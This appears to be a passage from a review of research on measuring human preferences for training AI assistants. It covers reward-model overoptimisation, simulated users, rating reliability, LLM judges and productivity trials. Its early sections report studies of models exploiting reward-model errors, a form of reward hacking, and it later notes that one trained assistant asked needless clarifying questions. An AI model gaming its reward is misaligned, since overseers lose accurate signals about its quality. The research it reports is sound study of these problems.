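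In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

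They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The predicted reward kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and is back where it began at twice that distance. The researchers settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b × ln d in place of b × d.

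Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The drift penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, developers still need an outside check, such as fresh human judgments, to know when to stop.

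### Newer reward models

Newer kinds of reward model have not removed the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in assistants trained on rubrics, the expert checklists that some laboratories use for open-ended work. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%, a gap of 44 points. That loss was modest, but on science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These tests used different questions from the training set, where the researchers found the most damage.

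DPO dispenses with the reward model but still over-optimises. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it shows the same pattern, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. Another review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that developers can slow the problem by retraining the reward model on fresh feedback, though each round helps less than the one before.

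A fall isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which rates every answer too highly by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the answers it rates highest does no harm. The harm depends on whether the model's errors favour answers that training can make more common.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows training to go. They repeated the 2022 set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also prove a limit for a simplified version of the problem, in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

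gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the others. This simplification assumes that answers have nothing in common with one another, whereas a real reward model can identify a good answer that resembles one in its training data.

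A formula of this shape nevertheless accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It implies steeply diminishing returns. If data is the limit and p is close to 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by only about 10%. Allowing more drift without more data adds nothing to the possible gain and gives the assistant more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

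In all these language-model experiments, a program produced the gold score, so the experiments show how one model's judgment differs from another's. People may respond differently to the same answers.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues used it rewards one reply at a time. This discourages an assistant from asking questions, because a finished draft usually looks more helpful than "Who is this letter for?", even if the question would save three rounds of corrections. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the conversation turns out:

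reward for a reply = average of R over simulated continuations of the conversation

R = task result − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The task result might be the share of programming problems solved or how closely a finished document matches a target article. The length term penalizes the text the user has to read and write, at a rate λ. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

To get the continuations, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates a user with a goal that the assistant has to discover. After each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue for a few turns, and the reward is the average score of these conversations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and the amount of computation. The assistant, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was then trained on these rewards with standard methods such as DPO.

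In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama model immediately writes one that also removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM first asks about the user's requirements. A judge that looks only at the next reply prefers the immediate code, but the conversation reward is much higher for the question.

With simulated users, the version trained by DPO during live simulated conversations did better than the original Llama model and than the same model with instructions to ask questions:

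| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing: similarity to target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Interactivity improved far more than the task results did, but this larger gain is less impressive than it looks because the training reward included a judge's rating of interactivity.

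The researchers then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of these three assistants. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They exchanged at least eight messages with it, then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10. Documents written with CollabLLM averaged 8.50. People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the one told to ask questions. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said that CollabLLM had asked them to repeat information.

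The headline result is a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. That number matches the difference in how many people rated their document "very good", which was 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the original model. These percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.569 × 0.431 ÷ 58 + 0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 61) ≈ 17.7 percentage points

So the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 35 points. The evidence that people found CollabLLM more engaging is somewhat stronger, at 63.8% against 42.6%, with a similar margin of error.

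The trial also can't show that looking ahead caused the improvement, because no participants used a version of Llama that had received the same extra training with rewards for single replies. The researchers made that comparison only with simulated users, where looking ahead did help. The training may also have made the assistant ask too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification of 28% of questions that were already clear, up from 10% for the original model.

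### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user has the same role as the practice partners in the game experiments, and the same problem can arise if it doesn't behave like a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots, which made it vaguer and less cooperative.

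Language-model judges gave the assistant higher scores after it trained with the role-player. Its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to that simulator, and from 60.9 to 72.9 when it talked to the more realistic one. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they chose it over the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the realistic simulator 58.1% of the time.

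This resembles the behavior of Hanabi agents that score well with copies of themselves and poorly with unfamiliar partners. A 20-point rise in the training reward made no detectable difference to people's choices, which provides some of the human evidence that the gold-model experiments lack. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did.

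This result doesn't overturn CollabLLM's trial, although CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-player. Suh and colleagues used smaller assistants and rewarded them only with judges' ratings, without a measured task result or a penalty for length. Their participants also chose between two replies shown side by side at every turn. That format may favour a reply that looks good immediately, which is the bias that Wu and colleagues wanted to remove. Someone choosing between a draft and a question may well pick the draft, even if the question would have led to a better document.

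### Keeping the differences between people

A longer view of the conversation doesn't help the experts and beginners with opposite tastes if the reward still averages their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a single number doesn't show whether raters disagreed, and they mention two alternatives that other researchers have proposed.

A distributional reward model predicts the range of rewards that different people would give. If a group chooses bare code 90% of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for that group. The model could therefore represent the users in the example as half at +2.2 and half at −2.2, whereas indifferent users would all be at 0. The average is zero in both cases, but the assistant could take the wide spread in the first as a reason to ask whether the person wants an explanation. A personalised reward model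 takes information about the person as an input, so it can give bare code a high reward for an expert and a low one for a beginner.

Either approach needs more than a pile of anonymous choices. If each person compares the two answers once, divided users and indifferent users both choose A half the time, and no calculation can tell them apart. If each person judges two similar pairs, their two choices would match this often in the divided population:

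0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

Among indifferent users, they would match only 50% of the time. So developers have to record who made each choice and ask the same people repeatedly, which also helps identify raters with no stable preference. The reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments needed 2,000 comparisons, far more than most people would agree to make, so a personalised model has to learn mostly from everyone's choices and adjust to each user with a few of their own.

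An assistant can also adapt to someone by reading their past conversations, without a separate reward for each person. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested how well language models do this. They invented 100 users with 1,300 preferences in total and placed clues to those preferences in long chat histories. Some users stated a preference outright, while others revealed it only through remarks spread over several conversations. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then answered questions where the preferences mattered, such as requests for recommendations.

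Performance fell as the histories got longer and the preferences less explicit. The models also had difficulty applying a preference to a new kind of situation, such as inferring that someone who likes eco-friendly cosmetics might want eco-friendly cleaning products. They did much better on multiple-choice questions, but Guo and colleagues suspect that the models were often just picking the option that looked different from the rest. When the models had to judge one option at a time, their scores were usually closer to chance.

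Because the users were fictional, the test measures whether a model can find and apply a preference, but not whether a real person would be happier with the result. Real users may be harder to serve, since their tastes change and they sometimes want an exception. A personalised reward model would face the same difficulty if it had to learn about people from their conversations. It could reward bare code for an expert only if the conversation history showed that the person was an expert.

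## Studies of how reliably preference can be measured

Methods that train on people's answers, including personalised reward models, can only work if those answers contain a preference to learn. That depends on whether the measure is reliable, meaning it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid, meaning it measures what it claims to. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will probably give the same ratings next week as this week, so the ratings are reliable. But if the developer wanted to know which replies comfort people, the ratings aren't valid, and repeating the question won't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or checking statistically whether different groups respond to the same item differently.

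Repeating a question reveals answers that vary at random, and those answers can't be valid. But in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two less common datasets that made such checks possible.

### One greeting, three ratings

In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot replies on a scale that goes up to 100, and some of them met the same reply to the same message more than once. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot, which offered to help, and scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of ratings in which one person scored identical content from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They then judged what each case most likely reflected:

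| Likely explanation | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference (a "non-attitude") | 25 | The greeting |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

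The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers months apart were barely related. Many people seem to answer such questions without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Someone who constructs a preference on the spot does have considerations in mind but weighs them differently each time. They might find the answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another.

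The 44 cases show that these contradictions happen, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often, since they looked only at pairs with a large gap. They also categorized the cases using their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This criterion nearly guarantees that small talk will be classed as a non-attitude, as all 18 cases of it were.

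Their broader figures are hard to interpret. The main analysis found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 out of 43,933, or 54.9%, with no clear explanation for the difference. The matching also started from the user's message. The message was identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the chatbot's reply was identical in only 65 of those. Developers want raters to give different scores to different replies, so neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves.

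### Absent preferences or a shifting scale

Raters use scales differently. One may give 70 as high praise, while another gives 90 to anything acceptable. This can distort comparisons between people, but it can't explain the three scores for the greeting, because they all came from one person.

That person could still have used the scale differently each time. If the greeting appeared beside other replies, 10 might have meant "the least useful of these" and 100 "nothing wrong with it". The rater may also have been scoring the conversation so far rather than the single reply. Either way, they might still consistently prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one. Researchers could test this by showing the same two replies several times and asking which is better, since a choice doesn't involve a number. Steady choices would mean that the scale was the problem, while an even split would suggest that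 the person had no preference. The greeting example shows that a single score can be badly unreliable, but without such a test, a lack of preference remains a plausible explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to account for differences in how raters use the scale by replacing the 15-point cutoff with one set for each rater. The share of inconsistent PRISM pairs fell from 54% to 46% with a cutoff of one standard deviation, and to 21% with two. But they calculated each rater's standard deviation from the differences between that rater's paired scores, so an erratic rater gets a higher cutoff. The adjustment therefore corrects for much of the inconsistency it should detect, as well as for scale use. For example, it can flag the same share of pairs for a rater whose paired scores typically differ by 2 points as for one whose paired scores typically differ by 40.

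A more informative comparison is with how much the person's scores vary across different replies:

reliability ≈ 1 − (variance of repeat differences) ÷ (2 × variance of all scores)

Suppose two raters' repeated scores both differ with a standard deviation of 15. One uses most of the scale, with a standard deviation of 30 across replies. The other stays in a narrow band, with a standard deviation of 12:

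wide range: 1 − 225 ÷ (2 × 900) ≈ 0.88

narrow range: 1 − 225 ÷ (2 × 144) ≈ 0.22

The same 15 points hardly matter for the first rater, whose scores still separate good replies from bad ones, but the second rater's scores are mostly noise.

### The same request in different words

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording:

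| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The averages also differ by 15 points, so one wording seems to have alarmed people more than the other. In the security pair, almost as many people gave the two wordings very different scores, but the averages are nearly the same. Since the wording didn't shift ratings in one direction there, much of the variation would cancel out with enough raters. A reward model can still learn from ratings with that kind of noise, but it can't correct for a wording that shifts most people's ratings the same way, because the shift looks just like a preference.

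There are only three pairs, and one researcher decided they were equivalent. Some raters may have seen a real difference between a request to ignore a reactor's alarms and one to maximise its power output. A follow-up survey used two pairs and 15 people, which is too few to settle the matter.

Inconsistency may also affect which requests a model learns to treat as harmful. Raters whose scores varied less within a topic rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the more variable raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient. The limits of the scale could also explain the difference, because someone who rates every request on a topic above 90 has little room to vary and so counts as consistent. The researchers compare each person's variation with that person's random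 baseline, which should remove part of this effect, but the same person may rate near the top of the scale on one topic and not on another. Requests on the same topic also differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater's scores should vary.

### How many comparisons a small preference needs

Asking people to choose between two replies avoids the numerical scale, but it introduces the order of the replies as a possible influence. Imagine that 10% of raters always pick whichever reply comes first, and the rest are evenly divided between A and B. If A always comes first, the share choosing A is

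10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

Raters who as a group have no preference between replies A and B can still appear to favour one if the same reply is always shown first. Showing each reply first half the time brings the result back to 50%, so careful experimenters randomise the order. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend showing some raters the same pair in both orders to identify those who choose by position.

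A real 55% preference is also easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of telling it from an even split, with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 783 comparisons

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% test and the 80% chance.

Raters with no preference increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose half the raters choose at random, while 60% of the others prefer A. The overall share preferring A is again 55%. Detecting the 60% preference among only the raters who have one would take about 194 comparisons, and including everyone else takes about four times as many. Letting people answer "no preference" would help separate the two groups. Survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

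The 783 comparisons also have to be independent. It's much cheaper to recruit 50 people and ask each for 16 comparisons, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 800 answers carry about as much information as

800 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 200 independent comparisons

That would be enough to detect a 60% preference, but far from enough for 55%.

### Two questionnaires about cooperation

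Researchers usually measure what a partner was like to work with by asking several questions, so that errors in individual answers partly cancel out. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* describes the development of two questionnaires of this kind. At least one of them was used by 409 people: the 94 Hanabi players, 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot, and 133 electric-car drivers who used a trip planner.

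The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The researchers derived the statements from eight qualities of a good partner in joint work, including being predictable and responding to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team, the partner and the respondent's own contribution. Respondents rate each statement in both scales from 1 to 6.

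Each Hanabi player played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with the learned agent Rainbow:

| Scale | Human | Piers | Rainbow | Internal consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Teaming: the partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Teaming: oneself | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.37 to 0.50 |

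The cooperativity averages still include a fifteenth statement that the researchers later dropped. It asked whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and they were unusually unsure about this one. Asking about confidence is an easy way to find questions that people answer without having an opinion.

Internal consistency, measured here by Cronbach's alpha, is how closely the answers to different statements agree. For k statements with an average correlation of r between them, it is roughly

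α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A high alpha partly reflects the length of the questionnaire. The cooperativity scale's alpha averaged 0.93 across all the studies, but with 14 statements, an average correlation of only 0.49 is enough to produce that. Three statements with the same correlation would give 0.74. Alpha also comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show that someone would rate the same partner the same way a week later, and none of these studies tested that.

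The trip planner's results show why a high alpha is weak evidence of validity. The planner suggests routes and charging stops, and the researchers considered it too passive for the teaming questionnaire. Yet drivers' ratings of how cooperative it was had an alpha of 0.91. Drivers may have given similar answers to every statement because they liked the planner.

### What the questionnaires predict

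The cooperativity scores correlated strongly with other opinions people gave in the same session, with average correlations of 0.74 for perceived competence and 0.57 for perceived warmth. The researchers warn that collecting these opinions together may have inflated the correlations. They leave it to future work to link the scores to task performance, errors, or how often people follow an AI's suggestions.

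The scales ranked the three partners in the order the researchers had predicted, but Rainbow was easy to tell apart from the others. It had trained with a single partner, and agents trained that way usually play worse with anyone else. Low ratings for a partner that makes more mistakes don't show that the scales measure anything beyond skill. A harder test would compare two agents with equal scores, as the 2021 Hanabi experiment did.

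Random error in a questionnaire also makes its relationship with anything else look weaker than it is. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was 0.35. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and the scores had no error, the corrected value would be

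0.35 ÷ √0.5 ≈ 0.49

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for it would raise the share of their variation that score accounts for from 12% to about 24%. Without the agent that played at random, the correlation would rise from 0.20 to 0.28, or 8% of the variation. Scores also contain error, because they depend partly on the luck of the cards. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation of 0.20 would become 0.40. Noise could therefore hide a moderate relationship between score and preference, but it could hide a strong one only if measurement were very poor. The true reliability of those ratings is unknown, so these figures only show how much it could matter.

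The same correction suggests that, when the partner was human, the cooperativity scale gave almost the same information as the measure of perceived competence. The two correlated at 0.84, and allowing for the reliability of both measures raises this to somewhere between 0.88 and 0.96.

### Answers that please the experimenter

People may also give the answer they think the researcher hopes for, or one that makes them look good. The Hanabi players rated their own contribution at about 4.6 whichever partner they had, even though they rated Rainbow's contribution far lower than a human's. The researchers suspect that some of this is social desirability, since few people like to describe themselves as uncooperative. But Hanabi forces everyone to cooperate, so the players may have been right that they contributed equally in every game. Two of the nine statements were about putting the shared goal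 first, and people answered them even though such statements make little sense in a game where nobody has a separate goal.

Participants' knowledge about a partner can also affect their answers. After the games but before the questionnaires, the researchers told players whether their partner had been a person or a program. This could explain some of the small advantage of humans over Piers, but not the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow, because players knew both were programs.

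Randomising the order and hiding identities don't remove participants' wish to please, but revealed preferences, such as choosing to keep a partner, are less affected by it.

### Simulated users with scripted preferences

A simulated user avoids many of these difficulties, since researchers decide its preferences in advance and can check whether an assistant satisfied them. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark built this way, with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings. The language model GPT-5.1 plays the user and follows rules about when to reveal each of four kinds of preference:

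- An unstated preference, such as a shoe size, comes out when the assistant asks.
- A flexible preference earns partial credit if the assistant can't satisfy it.
- An impossible preference, such as a colour that is out of stock, gives way to an alternative once the assistant reports the problem.
- A triggered preference appears only after the assistant mentions a feature the user hadn't thought of.

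The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. On completed shopping tasks, the models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 out of 1 for unstated preferences but only from 0.09 to 0.30 for triggered ones. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve their results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

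The benchmark tests a real skill that most earlier ones leave out, but its main score is a doubtful measure of satisfaction. In one task, the user has a gluten sensitivity and wants a protein powder. The six preferences are dairy-free, non-GMO, gluten-free, strawberry flavour, a pack of 19 servings and a price of up to $45. The non-GMO preference is worth 0.4 if the assistant misses it. Compare two purchases:

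safe for the user, but not non-GMO and the wrong size: (1 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.73

right in every way except that it contains gluten: (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

The second purchase scores higher, although the user can't safely drink it. Both purchases fail under a stricter measure that requires every preference to be met. Neither measure reflects how much each preference matters to the user.

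The simulated user is also more consistent than people are. Another language model call checks each of its replies against the script and the conversation so far, and the simulator tries again if they conflict. This makes the test repeatable, but assistants never face someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100. *ACCORD* acknowledges that real users are noisier and that better results may not translate into greater satisfaction. It also doesn't measure trust or frustration. An assistant could find every hidden preference by asking twenty questions, but a real shopper would probably leave before answering them all.

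### AI judges and real votes

Developers also use language models as judges, because they can compare far more answers than people can. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges predict which answers people vote for on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions. They tested the judges on sets of four answers to the same question, one from each of four levels of popularity, so that answers to popular questions wouldn't have an advantage.

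The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the ranking by votes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

| Method | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT as judge | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek as judge | −0.08 |
| Llama as judge | 0.00 |
| Claude as judge | 0.18 |
| Predictor using a general numerical summary of the text | 0.21 |
| Predictor using scores for logic, emotion and expression | 0.36 |

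Three of the four judges did no better than chance. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write more popular answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, popularity correlated more with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and slightly negatively with explicit logic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the best predictor had learned from real votes and they hadn't. The judges also seem to have given many answers the same score. Without ties, a rank correlation among four answers is always a multiple of 0.2. The median for Claude and Llama was 0.258, the value that results when three of the four answers tie and the judge's favourite is the second most popular. The judges picked the most popular answer in only 8% to 16% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing, but that may depend on how the researchers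 counted ties.

Votes are only a proxy for preference, because early answers have more time to collect them and well-known writers have more followers. Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 people to compare AI-written answers with matching human-written ones. People thought the human's answer looked more human in 93% of comparisons, yet they preferred the AI's answer in 60% (95% interval: 52% to 68%). The AI's answers were heavily reasoned, a style that doesn't match what earns votes. Rewriting them with less explanation raised the preference for them to 67%, but the intervals overlap, so the improvement is uncertain.

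An AI judge that fails to predict votes on a website might still predict which of two answers people prefer when they see them side by side, the format public voting leaderboards use. Someone comparing two answers for a researcher reads both and may reward thoroughness, while someone scrolling through a website votes for whatever caught their attention. A developer who replaces people with an AI judge has to decide which of these two kinds of judgment it should predict, then check its predictions against people in that situation.

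### When a preference really changes

A different answer next month doesn't have to be an error. The person may have learned something, as the simulated shoppers do when an assistant mentions a new feature, or may have grown used to a partner's habits. Researchers can separate error from change by asking the same people twice within a short time and again much later. Suppose the two early answers have a correlation of 0.8, and the early and late answers 0.6. If the questionnaire is equally reliable on each occasion, the correlation between the underlying preferences is

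0.6 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75

Error alone would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and real change would lower it further to 0.6, so each accounts for about half of the drop. The early answers must be far enough apart that people don't simply remember what they said, because remembering would make the questionnaire look too reliable and exaggerate the change.

A measure's reliability can also vary by task. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, the statements about one's own contribution had an internal consistency of 0.57 to 0.78 with the chatbots and at most 0.50 in Hanabi. People were freer to decide how much effort to put in with a chatbot, so their answers could reflect real differences in effort. The researchers recommend piloting the questionnaires in each new setting and giving them after every session, because a single rating at the end may blur several experiences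 together.

Their own studies involved only short sessions, and there is little evidence about longer periods. ProcessPrefBench, another benchmark relevant to how preferences vary, is based on only two users. Two users are enough to show that a preference differs between tasks, but too few to show whether the difference is typical.

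## Trials that compare what users like with what helps them

Even if researchers could measure preference perfectly, it would be a poor training target if people preferred systems that left them worse off. Testing for this means recording both what people like and how things turn out for them. It helps to separate three things:

- Momentary satisfaction is how people feel about a system while using it or just afterwards.
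- Later endorsement is whether they still approve of it after seeing the results.
- Measured benefit is an outcome that doesn't depend on their opinion of the system, such as a correct answer or a job finished sooner.

A student might enjoy a tutor who does their homework, then fail the exam and wish the tutor had made them do it themselves.

### Eight styles of advice

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, of which 14 were true and 26 false. For each claim, participants answered "true" or "false" and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and change their answer. After each final answer, they learned whether it was right.

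The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles and used each style for a different set of five claims. The Oracle style simply stated the key evidence. They designed the other seven to make people think harder:

- Scaffold Explanation reasoned step by step. For a claim that the Great Wall of China consists of reinforced concrete, it explained that the wall only had to withstand weapons such as swords and spears, so it didn't need concrete's strength.
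- Alternative Framing surrounded the evidence with distracting context.
- Socratic Questioning asked about missing information.
- Interpretive Alternative gave evidence and then raised doubts about what it meant.
- Triggering Distrust mixed the facts with absurdities, such as noble gases being "generous".
- Information Distortion altered or left out the key fact.
- Intentional Misleading argued for a wrong reading of the claim.

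Participants knew the advisors only by numbers and animal pictures, and ranked all eight at the end. Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it, but the styles differed:

| Style | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Significant gain? | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative Framing | 10.3 | No (p = 0.088) | First |
| Scaffold Explanation | 21.6 | Yes | Third |
| Oracle | No figure published in the text | Yes | Middle |
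| Information Distortion | 13.2 | Yes | Middle |
| Socratic Questioning | No figure published in the text | No (p = 0.57) | Middle |
| Triggering Distrust | 17.7 | Yes | Not high |
| Intentional Misleading | No figure published in the text | Yes | Near the bottom |
| Interpretive Alternative | No figure published in the text | No (p = 0.064) | Last |

The paper first reports that Scaffold Explanation produced the largest gain, but later reports that Oracle did. Oracle was clearly among the most effective styles, since its gain was highly significant (p < 0.001) and the changes people made after reading it were improvements more often than with the average style. Participants also finished fastest with Oracle and rated it the easiest to understand and use, but they did not rank it significantly above or below Scaffold Explanation, Information Distortion or Socratic Questioning.

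Sabouri and colleagues conclude that what people prefer and what helps them are often in conflict. The results fit a weak relationship better than a conflict. The most popular style still had an estimated gain of 10 points, which may be real even though it wasn't significant, and the least popular style had no significant gain either. People also disagreed about which advisor they liked. The published measure of agreement between their rankings, Kendall's W, is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 98 people, this means that the average correlation between two people's rankings was only

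(98 × 0.23 − 1) ÷ 97 ≈ 0.22

An assistant trained to use the most popular style would therefore have suited many of them badly.

The differences in accuracy are also less certain than they look. Each style had its own five claims, so a style could have done well because its claims were easier to correct. And since 65% of the claims were false, someone who always answered "false" would have scored 65%, above the 56% that people scored without advice. Advice that made people more suspicious could raise their accuracy without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. This may be why the absurd and distorted advice did so well. Giving different participants different styles of advice on the same claims, with equal numbers of true and false claims, would remove both problems.

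The ranking is still unusually informative because participants had already learned which of their answers were right, so it is closer to later endorsement than a rating given straight after a chat would be. People can notice that an advisor helps them and still not want to use it again. One participant disliked Interpretive Alternative "although it seems I got more statements correct with this pattern".

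### Software developers who felt faster

Participants who judged claims learned the answer within seconds. At work, people may never find out whether a tool helped them, because they don't see how the same job would have gone without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

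Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When it was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The main result was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

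after adjusting for how hard the developers expected each task to be. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, that is the difference between 80 minutes and 119.

The developers logged their own times, so they could have noticed the slowdown. They also predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Experts in economics and machine learning made even larger errors, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

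The trial measured a benefit and people's beliefs about that benefit, but not how much they enjoyed the work. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues list a willingness to trade speed for ease as a possible reason for the slowdown, but the evidence for it is unclear. Some better-supported reasons were specific to the setting. The projects were large, and the developers knew them very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A developer in an unfamiliar or smaller project might have saved time with the same tools.

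### What changed with newer tools

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
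| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. The evidence for an improvement since the first trial is somewhat stronger. Time with AI, relative to time without it, went from 1.19 to 0.82 among the returning developers:

0.82 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.69

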